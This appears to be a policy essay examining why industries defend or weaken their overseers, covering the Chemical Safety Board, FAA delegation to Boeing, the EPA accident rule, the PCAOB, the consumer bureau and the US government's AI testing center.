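The lessons of an accident are what economists call a public good. One company can use them without leaving less for the others, and once they are published, it is hard to stop anyone from using them. Private companies tend to produce too little of a public good because most of the benefit goes to others.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough investigation costs $2 million and that its lessons are worth $50,000 to each of 200 companies. The total benefit is $10 million, five times the cost, but no company would spend $2 million to gain $50,000. The company that had the accident has more reason to investigate, because it wants to avoid a second one, but it has little reason to publish what it finds.

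The American Institute of Chemical Engineers told Chemistry World in 2017 that companies may not share what they learn from accidents because of liability. An internal report that admits a design mistake, for example, could help people suing the company. Edward Speyer, a chemical engineer at a foam manufacturer, told Chemical Processing that in his experience most companies keep information about accidents in-house as much as they can. He said the Chemical Safety Board had given him access to information on dozens of accidents elsewhere, which helped him anticipate hazards he hadn't considered.

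The Board solves both parts of the problem. Taxpayers fund the investigation, and the company doesn't decide whether the public sees the result. The ban on using the Board's conclusions in damages suits also makes publication less risky for the company.

If this explanation is right, companies with few safety specialists should value the Board most, since a company as large as ExxonMobil can learn from accidents at its own plants around the world. The positions taken in 2017 loosely fit this prediction, assuming distributors have fewer specialists than the big manufacturers. But a single refusal to comment is weak evidence, and Courtney Malveaux, a lawyer who advises employers on safety, told Bloomberg Government that companies of all sizes rely heavily on the Board's recommendations.

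A trade association could pay for investigations with its members' dues. It would have more trouble getting evidence, because it has no subpoena power, and establishing credibility, because it would be investigating the companies that fund it.

Longview shows a limit to what published lessons can do. On August 28, 2026, the Chemical Safety Board (2026) announced that the company had been told in July 2025 that the tank was unfit for continued service and could fail. State investigators also found that the company had known for months that the tank's walls were dangerously thin. The mill already knew about the danger, so it needed a reason to act rather than a report about somebody else's tank. A fine can provide that reason. PaperAge's *L&I Publishes Damning Report After 6-Month Investigation of Nippon Dynawave Tank Rupture* (2026) gives the state's total penalty as $9,177,127 for 75 violations,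 the largest workplace safety fine in Washington's history.

### How one company's accident hurts the rest

Chemical companies also have reason to care about safety at plants they don't own. In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Executives at other companies concluded that the public would blame the whole industry. A vice president of Dow Chemical later recalled realizing that if another company had an accident, "all of us would be hurt".

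Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), tested whether this was true. They collected newspaper reports of accidents at American chemical plants and refineries between 1980 and 2000, and kept the 92 that hurt or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme. For each accident, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations moved from their expected values over the next five days. The sample covered 735 companies.

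Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same line of business about 0.3% of their share value. From Bhopal to the end of the 1980s, it cost them about 1.1%, or $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. The company that had the accident lost about 1.4% on average over the whole period, and a further 2.6% if an employee died.

The losses to other companies became negligible after 1989, when the industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, introduced Responsible Care, a safety and outreach program. Companies opened their plants to visitors and talked to local officials about risks. Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies then did less harm to other companies, but that members were no better protected than nonmembers when another company had an accident. They suggest that people who already know something about a plant's risks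 learn less from an accident there, and so have less reason to fear other plants.

Only about 4% of the study's observations come from before Bhopal, so the 0.3% figure is based on few accidents. Barnett and King tested whether public alarm had faded by itself in the 1990s by adding the time since Bhopal to their model, and it explained nothing further. They think the industry created Responsible Care partly because it feared another very large accident, and they don't claim that losses of this size were enough.

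The Chemical Safety Board started work in 1998, years after ordinary accidents at one company had stopped having more than a negligible effect on other companies' share prices. If shared reputation explains the industry's support for the Board, it is probably because companies fear a rare catastrophe. After one, an independent report can help the other companies by explaining what went wrong at the company responsible, which lets them show that their plants are different. But it can hurt them if it finds that the whole industry uses the same dangerous design.

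Companies would want fewer accidents of their own even without the worry about reputation. *The Impact of Industrial Incidents on Stock Market Volatility* links fatalities to falls of between $465 million and $720 million in a company's market value. That is roughly consistent with the older study's figure of 2.6%, which would be $520 million for a $20 billion company.

### What the Board would have to prevent

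The Board is cheap enough that it wouldn't need to prevent much. Take an accident that costs $300 million in damage, lost production and cleanup:

$14.4 million ÷ $300 million = 0.048

The Board pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of one such accident by about 5 percentage points, for example from 30% to 25%, which is equivalent to preventing one every 21 years. The required reduction would be 1.4 points for a $1 billion accident and more than 14 points for a $100 million accident.

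These figures leave out the value of lives. The Transportation Department has recently valued preventing a death at a little over $13 million in cost-benefit analyses of its rules. At $13 million each, the 11 deaths in Longview come to $143 million, about ten years of the Board's budget. Preventing slightly more than one death a year would cover the Board's annual budget.

Another check is to look at the industry's total losses. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Responsible Care in the Chemical Sector*, put the cost of accidents in the American chemical industry at $3 billion to $5 billion a year. The Board would need to reduce that by between 0.3% and 0.5%. Videos and reports used throughout the industry seem likely to achieve such a small reduction, but its small size isn't evidence that the Board has achieved it.

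### Companies follow the advice, but are there fewer accidents?

Shakeel Kadri of the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an engineering group, testified at the 2020 Senate hearing that the Board had investigated more than 130 major accidents and made 841 recommendations, 83% of which were "closed". The total has since passed 1,000 recommendations.

The Board closes a recommendation when the recipient follows it, but also when the Board decides that the recipient's response is unacceptable and further effort is pointless, or when events have made the advice irrelevant. The 83% is therefore an upper limit on adoption as of that date, at least for recommendations the Board had finished with. TribLive, a Pennsylvania news outlet, reports that companies tend to adopt the Board's guidance even though it can't enforce it.

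Some companies refuse to carry out the Board's recommendations. On October 19, 2026, the Chemical Safety Board announced on its *Media Room* page that Yenkin-Majestic, a paint and resin maker in Columbus, Ohio, had failed to carry out the recommendations it received after a deadly explosion there in 2021. Publicity of this kind is nearly the only pressure the Board can apply, and it works best on a company that worries about its reputation.

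There appears to be no study showing that the Board's work has reduced the number of accidents. Such a study would be hard to do because everybody can read the reports, which leaves no comparison group of plants without them. The yearly counts are also small. According to Construction Reporter's *Future of Chemical Safety Board Appears Uncertain Heading into 2026* (2025), the Board processed 586 reports of accidental releases in five years, or about 117 a year. A count that small can easily change by 11 from one year to the next by chance, which would hide a real improvement of 10%. For disasters like Longview, which are much rarer, researchers might have to wait decades to detect an improvement.

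Researchers might do better by following particular recommendations. If the Board tells refineries to change how they handle overflows, a researcher could compare overflow accidents at refineries that made the change with those at refineries that didn't. The comparison would need to allow for the fact that the careful refineries would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran faced the same problem when they studied Responsible Care, the industry's own program, because companies choose whether to join. In a 2013 article they estimated that membership cut accidents at a plant by about two-thirds. That result can't be credited to the Board, but it suggests that accident prevention can be measured.

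### Subpoenas and the eight-hour rule

Companies give up little by supporting the Board. They pay it no fees, it can't punish them, and its conclusions can't be used against them in a damages suit. When the White House proposed closing the Board, it suggested moving the work to agencies that can issue regulations, and a company might well prefer an investigator that can only give advice. The advantage to companies is limited, though, because OSHA or a state agency usually investigates a deadly accident whether or not the Board does.

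How the companies respond to the Board's demands is a better test of their sincerity. Transocean, which owned the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, refused to comply with the Board's subpoenas after the 2010 explosion that killed 11 people. It argued that the Board had no authority over an accident on an offshore rig. A divided federal appeals court ruled against the company in 2014.

ExxonMobil fought subpoenas too, after an explosion at its refinery in Torrance, California, in 2015. A large piece of debris had landed close to tanks of highly toxic hydrofluoric acid. The Board wanted records about the acid, and the company objected that the explosion hadn't released any from those tanks. The objection had a legal basis, since the law directs the Board to investigate releases. But other refineries would want to learn from a near miss like this one. A federal appeals court ruled largely for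 the Board in 2019. ExxonMobil belongs to the association that was lobbying for the Board in 2025.

Companies also resisted parts of the Board's accident-reporting rule. The 1990 law required the Board to make companies report serious accidental releases, but the Board issued no such rule until 2020, after environmental groups sued and a judge ordered it to. The Board first proposed a deadline of four hours. Industry groups objected that managers would still be dealing with the emergency, and asked for more time and narrower definitions. The final rule allows eight hours. The objection was reasonable for the first hours after an explosion, and the groups were asking for a lighter duty rather than none. But complying takes little more than a phone call or a form, so the episode doesn't suggest that companies would accept much of a burden for the sake of shared lessons.

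These disputes are compatible with a real interest in safety, because a company's interests change once it has an accident. Thousands of American plants handle dangerous chemicals, and by 2020 the Board had averaged about six investigations a year. In a normal year, then, nearly every company can learn from the Board's findings without being investigated itself, and trade associations speak mostly for these companies. A company under investigation faces lawsuits and bad publicity, and its lawyers will advise it to hand over as little as possible.

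The industry's interest in safety seems real, but supporting the board costs companies little. Companies that were merely content with a harmless overseer would have had little reason to care whether the White House closed it, and the Council had no need to lobby a president it was trying not to offend. Engineers like Speyer also describe specific uses for the reports. But the Council's support shows only that its members think the lessons are worth more than the small cost of asking Congress for $14 million of public money. It doesn't show how much of their own money they would spend on safety, and the Council has opposed binding federal rules on accident prevention that would make them spend more.

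## Defending the body while limiting its powers

The American Chemistry Council lobbied to save the Chemical Safety Board, which has no power to punish the council's members, and challenged in court a safety rule from the EPA, which can penalize them. Aircraft makers sought to protect some of the FAA's work and limit its powers in the same law. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 keeps the aircraft registry open during government shutdowns, as their trade groups had asked. It also made it harder for the FAA to do design checks itself rather than delegate them, a change Boeing had lobbied for.

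### Corrosive capture

Stigler and his followers mostly studied regulation that protected an industry by keeping competitors out. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases where organized firms make regulation weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest. These firms want existing rules to cost them less, through softer wording, narrower application or fewer penalties, rather than new rules to use against rivals. Moss and Carpenter consider such pressure "probably now considerably more common" than industry efforts to expand regulation. One likely reason is that lower costs can benefit a whole industry, while a barrier to entry helps some firms and hurts others.

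An overseer's formal authority can grow even as firms work to limit its powers. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the national banks and federal thrifts they supervised. The rulings expanded the agencies' jurisdiction but removed the protection that state laws had given those lenders' borrowers.

The remedy also differs. Congress could end the airlines' protection by closing the Civil Aeronautics Board, but closing a safety agency that industry has weakened would only remove what is left of it. In the worst cases, Carpenter and Moss suggest building a stronger replacement. They ask for the same proof of this kind of capture as of any other, including evidence that the firms intended the change and worked for it. They also think a vote in Congress is less likely to count as capture than an agency quietly regulating less,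 because voters can punish legislators. Boeing is therefore hard to classify, because one of its biggest successes was a statute.

### How delegation works

The FAA has let company employees do some of its checking since the 1950s. In 2005, with support from Congress, it created Organization Designation Authorization, a system designed to expand the practice greatly (Everett Herald's *FAA's cozy relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout*). The agency had previously appointed individual engineers and dealt with them directly. Under the new system, it approves a unit inside the company, and the company runs the unit.

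The company and the FAA first agree on a manual that lists what the unit may do. For each new design, the agency decides which findings to make itself. Members of the unit make the rest, for example by checking a test report against the relevant regulation and signing on the FAA's behalf. They remain on the company's payroll and work under the FAA's supervision.

The FAA has a good argument for delegating work, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. In March 2019 Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting administrator, told a Senate subcommittee that doing all the delegated work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Even with the money, the FAA would have to recruit many of those people from the companies it regulates. Delegation also lets its specialists concentrate on the features most likely to be dangerous.

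The safety record gives some support to the FAA's practice of delegating checks. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers in the United States fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018, while delegation expanded. Better equipment and pilot training probably deserve much of the credit, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that delegation is dangerous in itself. Which checks the FAA delegates, and whether it can take them back, matter more than whether it delegates at all.

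### What manufacturers wanted from the 2018 law

Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more for years. In a 2012 law, it told the agency to consider how to expand the use of company employees, over the objections of some FAA staff. The law's supporters wanted American manufacturers to keep up with foreign competitors (Claims Journal, 2019).

Boeing wanted the FAA to delegate more authority to it. The company spent $15 million on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2018 and hired outside lobbyists to work on delegation, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Congress gave Boeing its power* (2019). The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group that Boeing helps fund, also backed the delegation program. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) describes the resulting provisions as a few short paragraphs in 463 pages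 of legislation. Boeing also helped write a report that congressional aides consulted while drafting the law, according to a summary of that investigation in International Business Times' *Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*. Boeing mainly argued that a slow FAA put it at a disadvantage against Airbus.

The new law required the FAA to fully delegate every function listed in a company's manual, unless an inspection or investigation showed that a limit was needed for safety. The FAA could still take a function back, but it now needed a reason to do a check itself, where before it had been free to choose. AirInsight's *Congress has created a costly international patchwork quilt* (2019) therefore goes slightly too far when it claims that the agency could no longer decide whether to delegate. Doug Anderson, a former attorney in the FAA's legal office, said the law "mandated regulatory capture" (quoted in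 Understanding Society's *Regulatory delegation at the FAA* (2019)).

The lobbying shows that Boeing wanted less FAA involvement when the agency was already delegating a great deal. The law did not cause the 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had certified the airplane in March 2017, under the older rules, and President Trump signed the law on October 5, 2018, less than four weeks before the first crash.

### What investigators found after the crashes

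A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. In both, a new software system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a single sensor was giving it false readings.

The FAA never thoroughly analyzed MCAS. Boeing made the system more aggressive late in development and did not submit the change for review in a safety assessment. Laris, Duncan and Aratani (2019) concluded in *FAA continues to de-emphasize hands-on scrutiny of safety* that the agency's deferential approach had let Boeing submit documents that obscured the danger.

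The fullest American inquiry, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff published in September 2020, treats delegation as a conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39% of responding employees who worked on the FAA's behalf said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some employees in this role knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

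Besides delegation, the inquiry blamed design flaws, wrong assumptions about how pilots would react, and management failures at both Boeing and the FAA (Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FAA's 'cozy' relationship with Boeing at issue again after Alaska Air blowout*). A larger FAA staff might have missed MCAS too, since an engineer can't examine a change that nobody reports. But the FAA has representatives inside the company because they should hear about such changes more reliably than outside inspectors would, and in this case that arrangement failed.

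Boeing clearly intended to reduce the FAA's role and worked for it, which meets one part of the test for corrosive capture. Some of the other evidence is only suggestive. In 2013 the head of the FAA office that oversaw Boeing left for the Aerospace Industries Association, and he later returned as the agency's top safety official (POGO's *Corrupted Oversight*). He defended the FAA's certification process before the Senate in 2019, but he may simply have believed in it. The hardest part to prove is that the 2018 law moved policy away from the public interest, because some delegation plainly serves that interest. The strongest evidence is the clause that made full delegation the default, because a company that only wanted to spare the FAA routine work would not have needed to limit the agency's choice about whether to delegate the rest.

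### What Congress took back, and what the FAA returned

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020, repealed two provisions of the 2018 law that had pushed the FAA to use delegation fully, according to the Congressional Research Service. It also outlawed putting undue pressure on members of a company's unit or giving them work that conflicts with their certification duties. The FAA now has to approve new members, and it must check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before it delegates findings that depend on those assumptions.

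The law did not end the conflict of interest. In February 2024, an expert panel required by Congress reported that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had made retaliation harder, but that it was still possible, particularly through decisions about pay and layoffs.

The FAA also withdrew some of Boeing's authority on its own. In 2019 it took over the final safety check and airworthiness certificate for every new 737 MAX, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production problems. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA alternated weeks doing this work. Their findings were similar, so in July 2026 the agency restored Boeing's authority for all 737 MAX and 787 jets (Funk (2026), in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Alternating weeks was a sensible test, though Boeing's staff knew the FAA would compare the results. The agency's administrator, Bryan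 Bedford, said its inspectors could now spend more time finding defects earlier in production.

But these certificates concern finished aircraft, and MCAS was a flaw in the design. The two airplanes that crashed, killing 346 people, would have passed an honest final check because they matched the design the FAA had approved. Withdrawing the certificates put pressure on Boeing and helped with problems in its factories, but the 2020 law did more to address the failure behind the crashes.

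The FAA separately limited 737 MAX production in January 2024, after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. It has since raised the limit from 38 aircraft a month to 47. An agency that can limit a company's monthly output still has considerable power over it, regardless of who signs the certificates.

The crashes also weakened the foreign trust in the FAA that exporters rely on. China grounded the MAX two days before the United States did. European regulators conducted their own review and cleared the airplane in January 2021, two months after the FAA.

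### The rule the chemical industry fought

The EPA's Risk Management Program applies to plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals. The agency tightened the program in January 2017, loosened it in December 2019, and tightened it again in March 2024. The 2024 rule made some plants study safer technologies, gave employees a larger role in safety decisions, and required plants to share more information with nearby residents.

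Six trade groups filed a petition for reconsideration and a lawsuit on May 10, 2024. They included the American Chemistry Council and the chemical distributors' association (EPA, 2024), the two groups that had spoken up for the Chemical Safety Board. The EPA rejected the petition that December.

Chemical companies had argued that the existing program was working, that the rule repeated much of what OSHA already required, and that publishing details about hazardous chemicals could help terrorists choose a target. The complaint about overlap has some merit, because OSHA's safety standard covers many of the same plants. There is also evidence that the industry takes the terrorist threat seriously and wasn't just using it as an excuse. When a federal program against chemical terrorism lapsed in July 2023, the Council lobbied Congress to restore it, although that program could fine a plant or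 order it to stop operating.

The second Trump administration has largely sided with the industry. On February 24, 2026, the EPA proposed to rescind or scale back many of the 2024 requirements (Holland & Knight's *EPA's Proposed Rule Signals Rollback of Chemical Safety Requirements* (2026)). The agency's reasons include that the requirements duplicate OSHA's and that some lack specific data showing they prevent accidents, according to a summary published by the Office of Management and Budget. In August, Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in the year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026)). The 2024 rule remains in force until the EPA finishes, but plants don't have to meet most of its new requirements before May 2027.

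The EPA estimates that the rollback would save companies $235 million to $242 million a year. That is more than 16 times the Chemical Safety Board's annual budget. The savings can be set against the estimate that accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year:

$240 million ÷ $5 billion ≈ 5%, and $240 million ÷ $3 billion = 8%

So the requirements would have to prevent roughly 5% to 8% of those losses to pay for themselves. This estimate is rough because the program also covers plants outside the chemical industry and the loss figure may leave out much of the harm to workers and neighbors. An 8% reduction seems possible, but a company could reasonably doubt it. Advice from the Chemical Safety Board, however, would cost the company nothing unless it chose to follow the advice.

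### The auditors who took no position

Some industries have said very little when their overseer was nearly abolished. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The PCAOB sets standards for the auditors of public companies, inspects their work, and can fine them. In April 2025 House Republicans proposed closing it and moving its duties to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

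*Audit Watchdog Created After Enron Might Be Dismantled* (Maurer, 2025) reported that accounting firms called audit oversight necessary but took no official stance on the plan. The PCAOB's defenders were former regulators, academics and investors. German regulators wrote that they were "bewildered" and would have to reconsider their agreement with the United States. In a statement, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA, 2025) praised "healthy oversight" and offered to assist policymakers, but did not ask them to keep the PCAOB.

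The institute's president, Mark Koziel, had been more candid in a speech early that year. He said the public had barely heard of the PCAOB and asked of its possible end, "who would oppose it?" (Accounting Today's *AICPA prepares for the possible end of the PCAOB*). He described Paul Atkins, the nominee for SEC chairman, as a former employee of a large accounting firm who was friendly to the profession. But he also saw advantages in retaining the PCAOB. It keeps some of its criticisms of a firm confidential, and Koziel worried that they could become public under the SEC.

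The firms had reasons to welcome a change. They had fought the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, over strict standards and record fines, though the group representing the largest firms had never called for the board's closure (Sibayan 2025, *House Committee Publishes Proposal to Eliminate the PCAOB*). Koziel's institute might also have regained the job of writing audit standards, which it had lost to the PCAOB. The SEC had no audit inspectors, while the PCAOB employed nearly 500 people in its inspection division. If the SEC had inspected less, auditors would have faced less scrutiny but kept their customers, because the law would still have required public companies to have audits.

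The House passed the bill by one vote in May. On June 19 the Senate's parliamentarian, who interprets its rules, decided that the provision to eliminate the PCAOB would need 60 votes, which Republicans did not have (Flook, 2025, *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*). The PCAOB survived because of a Senate rule rather than support from the profession.

The PCAOB has since become easier for the firms to accept. A retired partner of Ernst & Young took over as chairman in 2026. In June the PCAOB proposed dropping some quality-control requirements from 2024, including one that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In November it approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent, down from nearly $400 million in 2025 (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year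 strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). Firms had asked for looser quality-control rules, but the change of administration would explain most of these developments even without lobbying. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this isn't yet capture.

### The lenders who wanted a smaller bureau

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau faced more open opposition. Payday lenders brought the case that nearly ended its funding. In 2022 the US Chamber of Commerce, the American Bankers Association and other groups sued the Bureau over its plan to treat discrimination as an unfair practice, and also argued that its funding was unconstitutional. Bank groups had long wanted Congress to set the Bureau's budget each year and replace its single director with a commission. In November 2024 Elon Musk called for the Bureau to be abolished, when his company X was developing a payment service that it might have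 supervised.

The Bureau could request up to 12% of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses. Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee then proposed cutting that cap to zero in 2025. The parliamentarian blocked the proposal on the same grounds as the PCAOB plan, so they proposed 6.5% instead (Orrick's *Senate Parliamentarian rejects Senate's 0 percent proposal on CFPB funding* (2025)). Congress enacted the 6.5% cap that July. Applied to 2025, it would lower the Bureau's limit from about $823 million to about $446 million.

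The banks' record doesn't prove that they wanted the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau closed. A commission funded by Congress would be slower and easier to lobby, but it would still exist, similar to what Boeing wanted from the FAA. Payday lenders had less use for the Bureau in any form. Mortgage lenders, who relied on its rules for protection in court, asked the Supreme Court to leave those rules in place.

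### Which overseers industries defend

| Overseer or rule | What it offered the firms | Power over them | Fallback | What the industry did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA | Approvals that foreign buyers accept | Can stop sales | No sales, or foreign approval | Defended its staff and budget, but sought to limit its control |
| Chemical Safety Board | Lessons from other firms' accidents | None beyond subpoenas and publicity | OSHA, the EPA and the states | Defended it |
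| Chemical anti-terrorism program | Checks of workers against a terrorist watch list | Fines and closure orders | No equivalent federal program | Asked Congress to restore it |
| EPA's 2024 accident rule | Little that firms could not do themselves | Fines | The older, lighter rule | Sued |
| PCAOB | More credible audits | Fines and bans | The SEC | Took no position |
| Consumer Bureau, for mortgage lenders | A safe harbor from lawsuits | Fines and refunds | Unclear duties under the same law | Defended its rules |
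| Consumer Bureau, for payday lenders | Very little | Fines and refunds | Mostly the states | Attacked its funding |

Companies defended overseers that gave them something they could not easily get elsewhere, even if those overseers could also hurt them. The FAA can stop a manufacturer's sales, and the anti-terrorism program could close a plant, yet both had industry support. An overseer's power to punish seems to matter less for whether companies defend it than for what else they ask for. The FAA's defenders also wanted to limit its control, while the Chemical Safety Board had little power to limit.

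The auditors' position depended partly on what would replace the PCAOB. Its inspections make audits more believable, so audit firms had something to lose, but SEC inspections might have done the same job under a friendlier chairman. Aircraft makers had no such substitute at home. Without the EPA's 2024 rule, companies would return to an older version they had already learned to follow, which made the new rule easy to attack.

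This explanation could become circular if an industry's defense of its overseer is the only evidence that the overseer was useful. The FAA's shutdowns provide separate evidence, because they showed what manufacturers lost when its offices closed. The lapse of the anti-terrorism program does the same, because plants could no longer screen workers against the watch list. Nobody has observed American auditing without the PCAOB since 2002, so the firms may have stayed silent because they expected to lose little or because they did not want to oppose a plan that the new administration's allies were promoting.

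## AI developers and the US government's AI testing center

The AI testing center in the Commerce Department, which oversees AI developers, has a smaller budget and fewer powers than the Chemical Safety Board. The Board can subpoena a company's records, while the center sees only what companies agree to show it. Yet most of the leading frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, have asked Congress to make the center permanent.

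### Three names and no statute

The Commerce Department created the center in November 2023, at President Joe Biden's direction, as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards for many industries. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's promise that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards." The current name, CAISSI, replaces "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term.

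The center still does much of the same work under its new name. It tests models before and after release, does research with developers, and writes guidance on subjects such as the statistics of AI testing. According to NIST (2026), developers frequently hand over versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model could do for someone who bypassed those safeguards. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings.

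Developers would have trouble getting this help elsewhere. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear defense among the federal resources that no private company can replicate. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon has good reason to consult federal experts on those weapons.

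OpenAI and Anthropic made the first testing agreements with the center in 2024. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026 and that the center had renegotiated the first two.

Testing is voluntary, so a developer can refuse to submit a model, or submit it and ignore the results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that nobody in the federal government has a legal duty to listen to the center either. Congress funds the center but has never passed a law establishing it, so a president could close it without a vote. The center got $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

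### How much larger is the British institute?

Supporters of a bigger budget for the center often compare it with Britain's AI Security Institute, which does similar work, but they disagree about how much the two budgets differ.

| Source | Britain's funding compared with the center's | Britain's staff compared with the center's |
|---|---|---|
| Software & Information Industry Association, February 2026 | 10 times | 10 times |
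| Transformer, July 2026 | Almost 6 times | More than 3 times |
| Associated Press, November 2026 | About 8 times | Not given |

Comparisons of the British and American budgets differ mostly because they use different figures for the American one. The Associated Press story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), uses the center's $10 million appropriation, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer counts $15 million, adding half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund that was spread over two years. Its "almost six times" therefore implies a British budget of just under $90 million, only a little above the other estimate. The trade association's figure, which appears in Office of Senator Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), is probably the same comparison rounded up.

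Both staff figures could be right only if the center roughly tripled its staff between February and July, and nothing suggests that it did. Transformer's lower figure seems safer, since the trade association that gave the higher one was arguing for a bill to strengthen the center.

The work of Britain's institute is also more visible in what developers publish. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities found by the British testers and none found by the American center. The center may have reported problems privately, but customers would not learn that from these reports.

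### Who asked Congress to save it

The first requests came in 2024, while Biden was still president, when the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit, organized two coalition letters. The July letter had more than 45 signers (Gastfriend, 2024, *Leading Tech Advocacy and Industry Groups Call on Congress*). The October letter had more than 60 and urged congressional leaders to pass a law by the end of the year (ITI and ARI, 2024).

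| Date | Request | Frontier AI developers that signed |
|---|---|---|
| July 29, 2024 | Write the center into law | Amazon, Cohere, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| October 21, 2024 | Write it into law that year, with the necessary resources | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| April 21, 2026 | Increase funding for NIST and the center | None of the leading developers |
| June 2, 2026 | Make the center permanent and fund it | OpenAI, in its own policy paper |

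Anthropic and Google joined in October, but xAI signed neither letter. Congress didn't pass either of the two bills the October signers supported.

The 2024 signers mostly cited public trust. In July they wrote that the center could help develop voluntary standards for "de-risking adoption of AI technologies". A hospital or bank that isn't sure whether an AI product is safe may put off buying it. In October the signers added that without an American institute, other countries might write the rules. They asked for research, testing and standards, but did not ask Congress to let the center block a model.

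The 2026 letter is harder to interpret. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signers asked House appropriators to raise funding for NIST, including the center. The signers included the Software & Information Industry Association, the business software company Workday, universities and advocacy groups. The supporters quoted in the February document from Senator Todd Young's office likewise included that trade association but no frontier developer.

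The leading developers' missing signatures in April are weak evidence of their views. They may have lost interest, or not wanted to press the Trump administration's allies in Congress. But ITI, which had helped organize the earlier letters that many of them signed, was also absent, which suggests that the April organizers had a different mailing list. It also isn't known whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or the others lobbied for the money separately.

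In June, OpenAI made a more specific request. It asked for the center to have permanent authorization, adequate funding and the power to hire specialists quickly, much as the aircraft makers' trade group had wanted for the FAA. It also proposed new duties for developers and limits on what the center could do about them. *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, an OpenAI newsletter from the same month, says the center should take on major new responsibilities only after it has the resources.

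### Two directors and an acting one

The center had trouble keeping a director in 2026. In April the administration chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and removed him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realizing where he had worked. Transformer also attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. If that is right, the center's ability to recruit depends on the White House's opinion of a few companies, because many people qualified to test frontier models have worked for one of them.

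Chris Fall, who replaced Burns, resigned on July 20 after three months. Quartz (2026) reports that nobody gave a reason. Arvind Raman, who had been NIST's director for less than a month, took over as acting head. The Commerce Department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, but the center still had none in early November.

The Wall Street Journal reported on June 9 that administration officials had told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. President Trump had signed the order a week earlier. It directed the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyberattacks.

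A list kept by NIST shows that the center continued to release guidance and assessments of Chinese models, so the Associated Press overstated when it wrote in November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published on July 8, found the Chinese model's overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model released six months before GLM-5.2. Later that month the center and its British counterpart published an assessment of another Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the most capable American models averaged 28.5 as a group. The testers did not give separate results for each American model.

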